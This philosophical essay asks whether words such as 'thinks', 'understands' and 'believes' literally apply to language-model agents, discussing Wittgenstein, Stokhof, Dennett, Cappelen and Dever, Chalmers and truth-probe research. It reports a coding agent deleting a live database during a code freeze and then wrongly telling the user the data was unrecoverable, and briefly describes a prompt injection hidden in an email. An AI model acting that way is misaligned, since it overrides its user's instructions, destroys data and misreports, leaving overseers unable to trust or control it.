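Writers on AI have made little use of the idea of secondary sense, and the wider literature on Wittgenstein and AI is also small. Ball and colleagues note that the last concentrated treatment before their own collection, *Wittgenstein and Artificial Intelligence, Volume I*, was a 1998 book by Stuart Shanker. The collection has a chapter on psychological language by Arturo Vázquez Hernández and one on metonymy by Éloïse Boisseau. Other writers explain such talk in terms of metaphor or ambiguity.

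Making Science Public's *Polysemy, power and ethics in AI discourse* (2026) argues that some of the vocabulary of AI is deliberately ambiguous. The speaker knows both the rich everyday meaning of a word and the narrower technical reality behind it, such as statistical pattern-matching, and exploits the difference. Most politicians, journalists and members of the public know only the everyday meaning. This may well be true of some advertising, but it isn't true of the engineer and her colleague, who both know what sort of thing the agent is and gain nothing from a double meaning. If "thinks" were ambiguous, they could invent a separate word for software, but they would then use that word for the agent's mistakes, reasons and corrections, just as they use "thinks" now.

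Metonymy is calling one thing by the name of another associated with it, as when a waiter says that table six wants the bill, meaning the people sitting there. Boisseau (2024), in *The Metonymical Trap*, uses the idea to explain talk about machines. She distinguishes physical predicates, which apply literally to both people and machines, from intellectual or cognitive ones, which apply literally only to people. A mechanical digger, for example, digs a hole as literally as a man with a spade does. But when a pocket calculator "works out" how to split a bill, on her view a person has worked it out using the calculator. The trap is to forget this and think that the machine literally performs the action.

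Boisseau, who starts from Bennett and Hacker's argument about the brain, treats such talk as metonymy. Her account fits many remarks about what people do with AI very well. If a lawyer says that the agent has translated a contract, it is usually the lawyer who had it translated and who will answer for the mistakes. The account works less well for a mistake that only the machine makes, as when an engineer says that the agent thinks report.csv has been deleted. A waiter who says that table six wants the bill can name the people who want it, but the engineer can't name anybody who thinks the file has been deleted. The engineer knows that someone moved it, and the agent's developers have never heard of it. We could compare the agent with a person who had seen only the folder listing and would think the file had been deleted, but that person is imaginary, and metonymy needs a real one.

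Vázquez Hernández (2020), in *Wittgenstein and the Concept of Learning in Artificial Intelligence*, applies the idea of secondary sense to machine learning. He builds a small model that fits a straight line to a set of points, and compares "The model learned the best-fitting line" with "Today my daughter learned the colors at school". He calls the technical use of "learn" a "secondary or derived application" of the ordinary one and cites Wittgenstein's remarks on the doll and on Wednesday. He argues, against Hacker, that we can use a psychological word for something that doesn't behave like a human being without attributing a mind to it. People say that Rodin's *Thinker* is deep in thought without supposing that the bronze has a mind.

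The statue is a good example, but "learn" is a poor one on all three questions. A statistician can say instead that the program adjusted the slope and position of its line until the line lay as close to the points as possible. A student could pick up this use from the formula, and researchers are just as happy to say that they "fitted" the model. So "learn" looks like a technical term taken from ordinary language, as "force" was in physics. Vázquez Hernández also describes the technical use as an extension of the ordinary concept, sharing some of its features but not others. This is a different claim, because if "learned" has been extended to the model, the sentence about the straight line is literally true.

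### What could show that Wednesday is lean?

Nothing follows from calling Wednesday fat. A person who does so doesn't expect Wednesday to last longer than Tuesday, and nothing that happens on Wednesday could show him that he was wrong. If someone else calls it lean, the two have no way to find out who is right. Marchesin writes that our only criterion for understanding such remarks is a tendency to use the same expressions in the same circumstances.

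"It thinks the file has been deleted" is different. People can use it to predict that the agent will overwrite something, and the agent's next few steps may show that the engineer was wrong about what it thought. A colleague who has no inclination to use the word, and even dislikes all talk of thinking machines, can still understand what she expects, check whether it happens, and tell her that she misread the log. She also can't simply decide what the agent thinks, as a child can decide that the doll feels better now. This seems the most serious obstacle to treating her remark as a secondary use. It comes from comparing the examples, and neither Wittgenstein nor Diamond raised it.

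A defender of the secondary reading can reply that some secondary uses, unlike the one about Wednesday, guide what people do. Marchesin tells of the jazz musician Wayne Shorter, who asked his pianist Danilo Pérez to "put more water in the chords". Shorter couldn't have used other words for what he wanted, but he was giving an instruction, and Pérez could follow it well or badly. However, musicians like Shorter had to listen to the chords to judge whether they had enough water, whereas the engineer can find out whether the agent overwrites the file without that kind of skilled judgment.

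A better example for this reply is calculating in the head, which Kindi lists among the cases Wittgenstein calls secondary. Children first learn to calculate on paper or out loud, and only someone who has learned this can understand what it is to do a sum in one's head. Yet we can still check the result. If a boy has worked out 17 times 6 in his head, we expect him to say 102, and if he says 112, we can ask him to do it again on paper and find the slip. So a secondary use can support predictions and allow for correction. The difference between the engineer's remark and the one about Wednesday therefore doesn't by itself show that the engineer's remark isn't secondary.

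But nobody denies that a boy who does a sum in his head has really calculated. Calling this use of "calculate" secondary means that people have to learn another use first, and it casts no doubt on whether the word is true of him. If the engineer's "thinks" is secondary in the same way, her remark may be true, and the colleague who says that the agent doesn't *really* think anything needs another argument.

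He would do better with a case in which a psychological word has lost its usual connections, such as the dream reports Marchesin discusses. A woman may report that in her dream she believed there was a lion in the wardrobe, and that she opened the door anyway. She had no grounds for the belief, and it made no difference to what she did. Wittgenstein remarks that we don't call anything "knowing in a dream", and at most say "In my dream I knew". But the agent concluded from a folder listing that the file was gone, is rebuilding it for that reason, and will stop if someone tells it otherwise. In these respects its supposed belief is more like a waking person's belief than a dreamer's.

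Some of the engineer's other remarks about the same agent do lack these connections, such as her remark that it was dreading telling the boss. She doesn't expect the agent to do anything differently beforehand, and nothing in the log could show that it was looking forward to it instead. Yet she may feel that "dreading" is the only word for the tone of its apology. This use of the word is much closer to calling Wednesday fat.

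## Can the ordinary words be extended to language models?

Some words for what animals do now apply literally to machines. Nobody now hears "aeroplanes fly" as a metaphor. But not every such word has been extended this way, as English speakers don't say that submarines swim. If "thinks" and "understands" can be extended as "fly" was, the engineer may be speaking literally when she applies them to her agent.

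### Flying, sailing and swimming

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that asking whether a computer can think is no more interesting than asking whether a submarine can swim. In *The Hard Problems of AI*, Tiuninas (2025) treats the submarine as a borderline case of swimming. Most things that swim move themselves through the water and intend to go where they are going. A submarine moves itself but intends nothing, and "swim" has no exact boundary that would settle whether the word applies. We could agree to say that submarines swim, but that would not be a discovery about submarines or swimming.

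Intention can't be the whole explanation, because an aeroplane doesn't intend to go anywhere either, yet we say it flies. Perhaps English speakers had little use for "swim" because they already had "sail". They kept using "sail" for steamships, which have no sails. The verb no longer implied canvas and wind, but people still associated it with harbours, captains and departure times, which matter more to a passenger.

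It matters little whether we say that submarines swim, since we would expect the same things of them either way. The choice of word matters more with "understands", because a patient who hears that a chatbot understands her symptoms may decide not to see a doctor.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) refused to answer "Can machines think?" by examining the common use of the words, because he thought it absurd that an opinion poll could then settle the question. But he also predicted that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. His date was too early, at least for philosophers. He was also predicting only what people would say. If nobody contradicts a person who says that a machine thinks, that person may be right, or others may just have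 got used to the phrase.

### Decision or discovery

Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, imagines a community of robots that speak English but know nothing about how they are built. Each contains a switch, flip-flop 72, which is on when something looks red to the robot. A robot can say "It looks red, but it isn't really red" without having heard of the switch. When robot scientists find the connection, robot philosophers argue about whether seeing red simply is having flip-flop 72 on, repeating human philosophers' arguments about minds and brains.

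Putnam puts "knows" in inverted commas when he applies it to a robot. The robot's "knowing" plays the same part in its behaviour as knowing plays in a person's, and he says we have to decide whether it *is* knowing. He concludes that whether such robots are conscious calls for a decision rather than a discovery. He would prefer to call them conscious, because he thinks refusing to do so on the grounds that their parts are harder is as silly as discriminating against people for the colour of their skin.

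The argument depends on robots whose psychology matches ours throughout. We are to suppose that we already know how they behave and how their inner states are related, so nothing relevant is left to find out. Nobody knows this much about language models. The engineer has to find out whether the agent will search the other folders before it rebuilds the file, and the answer affects how she should talk about the agent.

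The philosopher Jerry Fodor recalled a very young philosopher telling him that whether animals can hear is a matter for decision, because "hear" is our word. Fodor objected that the issue isn't whether we ought to be polite to animals. Stokhof (2025) quotes the story in *On Travelling Concepts* and sides with the young philosopher. Stokhof thinks hearing has no hidden essence that would stop us from deciding, though we may decide well or badly.

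Each of them is partly right. We can decide whether "hear" covers a bat's response to sounds too high for human ears, but if we decide that it does, which sounds the bat hears is a matter of fact.

### What "understands" is used for

Stokhof's main claim is that many concepts travel, meaning that we use the same word in different activities and the concept changes a little to suit each. For example, someone may explain why a friend is angry, why an experiment failed, or how to differentiate a function. Stokhof doesn't think one of these is the real concept of explanation and the others fall short of it.

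He also accepts limits set by nature, including our own bodies and needs, and holds that an activity must have a point. Here he follows Wittgenstein, who wrote that a game has a point as well as rules. In one of Wittgenstein's examples, shopkeepers weigh lumps of cheese to fix the price. If the lumps often grew or shrank for no obvious reason, weighing them would lose its point, even if the rules stayed the same.

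Stokhof applies this to "understands", which he takes to ascribe an ability. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein describes someone who watches another person write the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and exclaims that he can continue the series. He may have thought of a formula, looked at the differences between the numbers, or just felt that it was easy. But someone could think of the formula without knowing how to use it. If he continues with 41, 55 and 71, we say that he understood, but if he gets stuck, he was wrong to think he could continue, whatever went through his mind.

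"Understands" differs from "believes". Somebody can believe something false, but if he gets an instruction wrong, he has misunderstood it. Understanding also comes in degrees. We say that somebody understands a thing completely, to some extent or not at all, but it would be odd to say that somebody somewhat believes that it will rain.

Stokhof adds that "understands" depends on a comparison class, as "tall" does. A girl may be tall for a twelve-year-old and short for a basketball player. Similarly, a pupil may understand calculus well for a school student but not well enough to teach it or to design a bridge. So the question "Does the chatbot understand calculus?" is unclear until we specify how well, compared with whom, and for what purpose.

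The ability is also connected with many others, such as the abilities to respond, care, deliberate and decide. Someone who sees drops on the window and understands that it is raining takes an umbrella. Someone who understands that a careless remark has hurt a friend may apologise or make amends in another way, and choosing how takes some thought about the friend.

Stokhof's watch reminds him to stand up every hour. It does so even when he is ill and ought to stay in bed, because it lacks that information and couldn't work out what to do with it. He concludes that the watch doesn't understand. A manufacturer could add a thermometer and stop the reminders when he has a fever, but the watch would still remind him to stand up in other unsuitable situations, such as during a funeral.

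A chat system does better here. If he tells it that he has a fever and asks whether he should still get up every hour, it can advise him to rest, and it can give different advice about the funeral. But he has to tell it he is ill, whereas someone who shared a house with him would notice.

### Has the word travelled or forked?

Stokhof asks when we would accept a machine as taking part in one of our activities, rather than giving a yes or no answer to whether generative AI understands. He thinks that doing the same thing as people, or doing it better, isn't enough. A cheetah outruns every sprinter, but we don't think of it as having beaten them, because we have no practice of racing against cheetahs.

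The activity also has to be close to ordinary human concerns. The computer Deep Blue shocked many chess players when it defeated the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but most people don't play chess. Answering questions and writing essays matter to far more people. This explains why people want to say that a chatbot "understands", though it is hardly evidence that it does.

The other requirement, which Stokhof calls autonomy, is a kind of unpredictability. A calculator gives results that its user couldn't have predicted, but people know the rules it follows because they wrote them. A lottery machine follows no rule that would help anyone predict the numbers. Nobody credits either machine with understanding. We value people for doing something new that others can still make sense of. In a conversation, for example, someone may bring up a related topic or look at the matter in a new way. In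 *From Calculus to Language Game*, Durt similarly distinguishes rigid from creative rule-following, and holds that only the creative kind requires understanding.

Stokhof doubts that current systems are autonomous enough, and gives the example of prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material a system has to read. A user may ask an assistant to reply to yesterday's emails, and one of the emails may contain an instruction to send everybody a different message instead. Stokhof thinks people don't fall for this because they are conscious, can reflect on what others are up to, and are free to refuse. But people do fall for fraudulent emails, and we don't conclude that they understand nothing. It matters how easily a system is fooled, whether it can learn to be suspicious, and what it does when a request makes no sense in the circumstances.

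His strongest reason for doubt is that understanding language takes the ability to act as well as to produce the right words. Stokhof says that a man doesn't know where Amsterdam is if he can say that it's in the Netherlands but can't find either on a map. Similarly, a student who can pick out Pythagoras's theorem from a list but can't use it in a calculation doesn't understand it. Teachers set written tests because people who can give the right answers can usually do the related tasks too. Chatbots lack bodies and do little except produce words, so Stokhof concludes that they can't understand language as people do. He says that if we insist on calling what they can do "understanding language", we are "forking the concept".

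Judged by Stokhof's own examples, the gap is now narrower than this suggests. A language-model agent can mark Amsterdam on a map and use Pythagoras's theorem in a program that it writes and runs. It can't do things that need a body, but Stokhof sees no reason in principle why a machine couldn't combine words with other actions.

He isn't sure this would undo the fork. If a person books a table by telephone and an AI system books one without using a body, we may be happy to say they did the same thing. This is harder to say about consoling a friend. The system can send a kind message, but a person might put an arm round her and say nothing.

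Stokhof also thinks that understanding language involves accountability, being willing and able to justify what one says and to answer objections. He mentions a person who asked ChatGPT who they were and was falsely told that they had murdered two of their children and were in prison. The false answer doesn't show that ChatGPT misunderstood the question, because a life story is the right kind of answer. But someone who understood what it means to call a person a murderer would want very good grounds before saying it.

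Stokhof doesn't say how to tell whether a concept has split in two or has only been extended to new cases. A split would give the word two meanings, as with "mouse". "She has two mice on her desk, and one of them is dead" sounds like a joke if one is an animal and the other plugs into her computer. "The pupil and the chatbot both understood the question" doesn't sound like a joke, even to someone who thinks it is false. This suggests that most speakers still use "understood" in one sense for both, and disagree about whether it is true of the chatbot.

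### Drift, definition and redesign

One way for a word to extend to machines is for its use to change gradually, without anyone planning it, as Beran thinks happened with "fly". The advantage is that people keep the uses that help them, but nobody checks what else those uses lead them to believe. For example, many people call any heavy cold "flu", and someone who says he has flu every winter may conclude that the flu vaccine doesn't work.

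Specialists can avoid this by giving a word a technical definition. In *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI*, Frasca-Spada found "belief" defined as "model of the environment" in writing on AI. She traces such definitions back to John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, who wrote in 1979 that machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs. Another definition treats intelligence as the ability to act in an uncertain environment in ways that raise the chance of success. She observes that a moth eating holes in an embroidery is intelligent by that definition. She likes the definition's breadth but thinks it leaves out much of what people mean by "intelligence".

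A definition of this kind can easily make the engineer's sentence true. If a belief is a model of the environment and the agent keeps a record of which files are in the folder, then the agent has a belief about report.csv. But it doesn't follow that the agent has reasons or would change its mind if she corrected it. Her colleague will assume both unless he knows she is using the technical sense. Frasca-Spada thinks much of the confusion in public debate about AI comes from such shifts between what specialists mean and what everyone else hears.

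Philosophers who practise conceptual engineering go further and try to replace a concept with a better one. Sally Haslanger asks what legitimate purposes we have for a concept and which concept would serve them best. For example, if people who can understand have certain rights and duties, we might ask whether AI systems should have them too, and widen or narrow "understanding" accordingly.

Stokhof has several objections to conceptual engineering. He asks who has the authority to say which purposes are legitimate, and doesn't see why it should be philosophers. He also asks how anyone would get a new concept into use, and finds it odd that conceptual engineers, who have practical aims, say so little about this. And he thinks they face a dilemma over values. If reality makes some concepts better than others, they are committed to moral facts that exist independently of us. If it doesn't, any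 concept seems as good as any other. He would rather add new ways of seeing a thing than replace one concept with another that is supposed to be correct.

Haslanger replies to some of this, as Stokhof reports in his notes. She wants social theorists, including those who study sexism and racism, to help explain what our words mean, rather than leaving the work to philosophers. She also denies that we must choose between saying that values are built into reality and saying that anything goes. She thinks people have made many of the categories they live by, but that a description using those categories can still be more or less adequate to the world. This answers the charge of relativism better than the question of how to change what people say. When astronomers voted on a definition of "planet" in 2006, textbooks soon adopted it, but nobody has that kind of authority over "understands".

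Stokhof faces the same difficulty. He ends his paper by saying that we control our words and that it is up to us how we use them. If "us" means everyone who speaks the language, then no one in particular decides, and usage drifts. If it means a smaller group, he too has to say who they are and why others should listen to them.

### What makes an extension legitimate?

The example of flu shows that a common use can still mislead people, so popularity is not enough to justify extending a word. The discussion so far suggests three standards for doing so, though none of these authors combines them this way.

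**Enough of the old inferences must survive when a word is extended to a new case.** Whether enough survive depends on which inferences listeners will rely on, not just on how many survive. A steamship has no sails, but a passenger who hears that it sails at noon still knows when to be on board. If ships that "sailed at noon" stayed in the harbour for days afterwards, nobody would have a reason to use the word.

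**Applying these words to language models can be useful.** A manager who hears "She understands the accounts" learns whom to ask and what he can leave to her. Similarly, if an engineer says that her agent understands the file format, her colleague learns that he needn't explain the format to it again. By contrast, saying that a falling stone understands gravity would tell us nothing beyond the fact that it falls.

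**It doesn't mislead.** Wittgenstein tells his readers to say what they like, so long as it doesn't keep them from seeing the facts. Tiuninas quotes this advice and applies it to AI. But whether a remark misleads depends on who hears it. The engineer's colleague knows the agent may have no record of last week's conversation, but a new customer may not know this. A use can also have a point for one person while it misleads another, as when a salesman says his product understands its users.

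Refusing to extend a word can also mislead. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, criticises academic publishers for telling authors that language models cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking. In Lin's view, this treats such thinking as all or nothing. Lin separates competence from agency and recommends asking which tasks a system can reliably perform and what kind of agency we attribute to it when we describe it.

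### An olympiad and a deleted database

In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The contest's graders marked the solutions, and the score was high enough for a gold medal. The solutions had to be proofs, so guessing the right number would not have earned full marks.

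Suppose a mathematician says that the system understood those five problems. Much of what she would infer about a student who understood them is also true of the system. It worked out what each problem required, gave reasons that experts could check, and did well compared with the best school students in the world. Her remark is also useful because it suggests that the system is worth trying on similar problems. It would mislead anyone who took it to mean that the system could also teach a struggling class, but people who understand a problem often can't teach it either. Her use of "understood" seems legitimate as long as she says what the system understood and compared with whom.

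In the same month, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted his live database. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nobody was to change anything, and had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes without his permission. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, which turned out to be wrong.

Before this happened, someone watching might have said, "It understands that it mustn't change anything." If Lemkin had asked the agent what a code freeze was, it would very probably have given him a good definition. But when we say that someone understands an instruction, we are mainly telling others that they can rely on that person to follow it, or at least to object or ask first. Lemkin could not rely on the agent in this way, although it could produce the right words. Stokhof describes this gap between words and actions.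 The remark would also have seriously misled Lemkin by encouraging him to leave the agent alone with his data.

People sometimes break rules they understand. If an employee had deleted the database, his manager would want to know whether he had misunderstood the freeze, forgotten it or ignored it, and could find out by asking him and looking at what else he did that day. We can try the same with an agent. If it keeps to a freeze in ordinary conditions and breaks it only when a test fails and deleting something would fix the problem, that looks more like ignoring the instruction than misunderstanding it. If small changes in the instruction's wording determine whether it obeys, that is a reason to say it never understood.

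A single incident doesn't show how often agents break a freeze, and the rate affects whether the word "understands" is misleading. An agent is more dependable than most employees if it breaks one freeze in a million, but not if it breaks one in ten. So the engineer may have good grounds for saying that her agent understands the format of report.csv, because it reads and rewrites such files correctly every day, but much weaker grounds for saying that it understands it must leave the backups alone. Until she knows how often it breaks such an instruction, she would do better to remove its permission to delete the backups.

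## Do accurate predictions or findings inside the model settle the question?

The engineer says that her agent thinks the file has been deleted, because this helps her colleague predict what it will do. Some philosophers hold that predictive success is enough to make such remarks true. Others would look inside the network, where researchers can now find patterns of activity that separate true statements from false ones. If either group is right, we can find out whether a language model has beliefs without first studying the rules for using "believes".

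### Treating a thing as rational

Suppose a woman is playing chess against a computer. She could try to predict its next move from the physics of its circuits (the physical stance) or from the design of its program (the design stance), but either would take far too long. So she assumes that it knows the rules and wants to win, and predicts that it will do what a good player would do in its position. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argues that a thing has beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and that there is nothing more to having them.

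This view is less permissive than it may seem, because it excludes things whose behaviour we can predict just as well without mentioning beliefs. Dennett considers a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The lectern does stay there, but anyone who knows that it is a heavy piece of furniture could have predicted that, so ascribing beliefs to it doesn't help. Ascribing beliefs to the coding agent helps a great deal, because nobody could work out from billions of numbers that the agent is about to overwrite a file.

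Dennett also denies that the stance is only a convenience for people who can't do the physics. He imagines Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle on Earth. When a man orders some shares, they can predict every vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the same order in other words, or by letter, and the market would have responded in the same way. Martians who don't see what these ways of ordering have in common miss a real pattern.

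Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues apply the idea to chatbots in *Large Language Models* (2023). If we suppose that someone running towards a bus stop wants to catch the bus, we can predict that she will wave to the driver. They think that talking this way about a language model also helps people phrase requests to it, explain its errors and judge how far to rely on its answers. It would help less with landing a rover on Mars, where physical models work better.

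In their view, whether people ascribe a mental state to something depends on how useful the ascription is to them, not on whether the thing has the state. Scientists may therefore have good reason to avoid an ascription that everyone else finds useful, for instance because it doesn't fit their theories of the brain. This account may explain why people talk as they do, but a remark can be useful and still false, as in Mallory's example of Siri and the cinema.

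Van Dijk and colleagues assume that nobody has access to anyone else's mental states, so behaviour is all we have to go on. Wittgenstein would reject this. In *Philosophical Investigations*, he considers the claim that only I can know whether I am in pain. He replies that, as people normally use the word "know", others very often know when I am in pain. The husband who watches his wife bring in the washing isn't guessing at something hidden behind what she does.

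Dennett is closer to Wittgenstein, because taking the intentional stance includes asking what a thing ought to believe given its evidence. But, like McCarthy, he was willing to say that even a thermostat has beliefs. A colleague who denies that the agent thinks anything can therefore accept all the engineer's predictions and reply that he never meant to deny that it has beliefs in the thermostat's sense. To answer the colleague, Dennett has to argue that this is all people mean by "believes", or all they should mean by it. Both are claims about how to use the word, and more successful predictions won't establish either.

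### From answering a question to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the much bolder claim that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They begin with something anyone can observe, which is that when somebody asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers correctly. They then argue that whatever reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and that whatever knows something also believes it. They add that answering is an action, that actions involve intentions, and that intentions involve goals. They conclude that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and plans.

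Cappelen and Dever deny that this is functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour. They say that answering questions is strong evidence of understanding, not that understanding consists in it. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, and the mere possibility of an innocent explanation shouldn't change our minds. In Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Cappelen and Dever think this likewise shows at most what we already knew, that our evidence could mislead us.

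They also defend their starting observation by arguing that people are excellent at telling what has a mind. If pressed, they would put our reliability well over 99 per cent. We don't find out years later that we were wrong about whether a neighbour or a refrigerator had a mind. ELIZA may have fooled some people, but only briefly, and people have now talked to chatbots for far longer.

But it is hard to see how anyone could check this success rate for chatbots. In Jones's case, the police can look for a witness. Cappelen and Dever consider the worry that we are only good at recognising people and animals, which happen to have minds. If so, our record with neighbours and refrigerators would tell us little about a new kind of thing. They reply that we also recognise minds in stories about creatures with very unfamiliar bodies. But the author of a story decides which creatures have minds, so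 readers can't be wrong in the way that users of a chatbot can. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophy has modelled the mind too closely on human beings, but holds that people's judgements about chatbots reflect a tendency to see them as human.

A follower of Wittgenstein can accept much of the argument. Cappelen and Dever start from what people see and say, and the connections they draw look rather like rules for using words such as "know". They imagine a man called Adam who agrees that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, has told him the capital of Spain, but denies that Claude knows it. If Adam treated schoolchildren the same way, no test could show him what they knew.

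But people learned these connections by talking about one another, and each step adds expectations that the previous one didn't establish. Someone can agree that the chatbot answered the question, and even that it knew the answer, without agreeing that it wants anything. Cappelen and Dever consider a critic who says that desire requires pleasure, which a chatbot can't feel. One of their replies is that, if so, we should conclude that the chatbot has some kind of pleasure, since we already have good evidence that it has desires. The critic is at least as likely to conclude that one of the earlier steps was a mistake.

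### Quasi-beliefs and thought logs

Chalmers avoids part of this dispute by speaking of quasi-beliefs when he asks what users talk to. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if we can make sense of its behaviour by supposing that it has the corresponding belief. Hardly anyone would deny that the engineer's agent quasi-believes that the file has been deleted. However, saying so doesn't answer her colleague if he asks whether the agent believes it. She also needs to know how people use "believes" before she can tell which quasi-beliefs the agent has.

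Researchers can already find patterns in a network that go with particular concepts. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) says he thinks this isn't enough, because a network in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". It also matters whether the system has an outcome as a goal or merely expects it. So he proposes a "thought log", a running list of what a system believes, wants and supposes, and how confident it is. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning and a judgement, with 80 per cent confidence, that a certain queen move will win.

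To fill in such a log, researchers need a theory of what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. Chalmers describes two main ideas. One is that a state represents cats if it occurs when cats are around, and the other is that it represents cats if it leads the system to behave in ways that suit cats. Many theories now combine the two, but he says nobody has a theory that is close to complete.

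One of his examples is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. From the network's activity, they could tell whether a given square held a black or a white piece. When they changed the activity associated with a black piece to that associated with a white one, the network made moves that suited a white piece. Another team altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. But when researchers gave it the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would be very unlikely to miss that connection.

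### How a truth probe works

The Othello researchers looked for facts about a board. A truth probe is more ambitious, because it is meant to separate true statements from false ones whatever they are about. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, make theirs as follows:

1. They collect statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and label each one true or false. One set has 1,594 statements, half of them true.
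2. They give each statement to a language model and record its activations, the numbers that the network computes along the way. Their main model has 32 layers. At each layer they record 4,096 numbers for the full stop at the end of the statement, by which point the network has processed all the words.
3. They fit a simple classifier to 1,116 of the statements. It takes the list of activations *h*, subtracts the average list *μ*, and gives the probability that the statement is true as σ(*w* · (*h* − *μ*)). Here *w* is a list of 4,096 weights, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Fitting means adjusting *w* until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The result is called a truth direction.
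4. They test the classifier on the other 478 statements, and then on statements of other kinds. The score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that it gets everything backwards.

The last step matters most, because a probe can succeed on familiar statements for the wrong reasons. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested an early probe on negated versions of the statements it had learned from, and the probe failed. If a probe rates "Paris is in France" as true but gets "Paris is not in France" wrong, it has learned to detect something other than truth.

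Poulis and colleagues find the same failure, but only in the early layers. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements scores close to 0 on negated ones, so it labels the true ones false. By the middle layers, it works on both kinds of statement. They explain this by showing that the early layers mainly encode whether a sentence contains "not", and that later layers encode truth separately.

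Levinstein and Herrmann went on to ask what a pattern would have to be like for anyone to call it a belief, rather than concluding that language models have none. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards. The pattern should generally get things right (accuracy) and fit together logically (coherence). It should work the same way across different subjects (uniformity), and the model should use it in deciding what to do (use). Neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone. Herrmann and Levinstein expect many patterns unrelated to belief to pass a test of coherence.

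### What the newer probes found

Evidence now suggests that probes respond to more than wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares them with a classifier that sees the words of each statement but not the network's activations. Both are trained on plain and negated statements about cities, then tested on negated statements about what Spanish words mean. The words-only classifier scores 0.50, while published probes of two Llama 2 models score 0.96 and 0.99. The probes do less well when they are trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one number is smaller. The words-only classifier gets all of these wrong, and the probe scores 0.07 on the smaller model and 0.55 on the larger.

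Poulis and colleagues find that their probes also do poorly on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on similar statements about two cities scores only 0.57 on these, while one trained on the five-city statements scores 0.82. The network's activity therefore carries information about whether the five-city statements are true, but along a different direction from the one that works for two cities. For simple facts, merely putting "Is the following correct?" before the statement produces a truth direction almost at right angles to the usual one. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with up to about nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and they say it is unclear whether larger models would give the same results.

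Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both the successes and the failures are real, because a network can have a general truth direction as well as specific ones for particular kinds of truth. The general direction is good for detecting falsehoods, but the specific directions worked better when they intervened on the network to change the model's behaviour. They suggest that the general direction may just be a combination of the specific ones and have no effect of its own. If so, it would be premature to call any of these directions the model's beliefs, since the general one is fairly uniform but fails on use, and those that pass on use are less uniform.

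In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest how truth directions could arise. They trained a very small network on text that grouped true statements with true ones and false statements with false ones. The network first memorised individual facts, and much later learned to separate true from false, which helped it predict the text that followed. This is a sensible but unusual use of the distinction. A person who notices that a website is full of falsehoods stops relying on it, whereas a network that only predicts text can use the same information to continue with more falsehoods.

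### Does a probe find a symptom?

Suppose the coding agent's provider adds a panel that shows which statements a built-in probe rates as true. The probe's makers labelled their examples by whether they were true, not by whether the model believed them. This makes little difference for Paris and France, but it matters when the agent is mistaken. The engineer's agent thinks that report.csv has been deleted, and it hasn't. A perfect probe for truth would rate "report.csv has been deleted" as false, while a perfect probe for the agent's beliefs would rate it as true. To find out which kind she has, the engineer needs another way to tell what the agent believes, and she can do that by looking at what it read in the folder, what it wrote and what it is doing now.

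A follower of Wittgenstein can therefore say that the probe finds a symptom of belief, as an inflamed throat is a symptom of angina, and that researchers rely on criteria to decide what it is a symptom of. They rely on criteria even when they intervene on the model, since the evidence that the Othello network represented a white piece was that it made moves suited to one. Chalmers himself says that a system that wants something will do what it believes will bring it about, and that this is plausibly part of believing and desiring. Wittgenstein would have called that a remark about grammar, meaning the rules for using the words "believe" and "desire".

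*Are language models rational?* (2024) also distinguishes representing something from believing it. The paper grants that language models have internal states that represent the world. But a belief is defective if it isn't true, whereas other states, such as suppositions, don't have to be true. So researchers who have found a representation still have to show that it should be judged by whether it is true.

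Cappelen and Dever also doubt that anyone can discover mental states by looking inside a system, although they don't argue from criteria. Suppose a researcher finds a part of an image-recognition network that responds most strongly to a certain arrangement of pixels. She says the arrangement looks like a dog's snout and concludes that the network recognises dogs by their snouts. But "snout" is her description, and something about the network has to justify it. They add that if thinking about Aristotle made neurons light up in the shape of Argentina, nobody would conclude that we were thinking about Argentina. Finding nothing inside a system wouldn't prove that it doesn't reason, either, because a person can follow rules of grammar without her brain applying them one by one as she speaks.

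Symptoms can still be very useful, and can show that someone isn't telling the truth about how he feels. Poulis and colleagues cite earlier research in which probes disagreed with a model's answers and were often the better guide when the answers were uncertain. If the agent writes that it can't find the file and the panel shows otherwise, the engineer has good reason to investigate.

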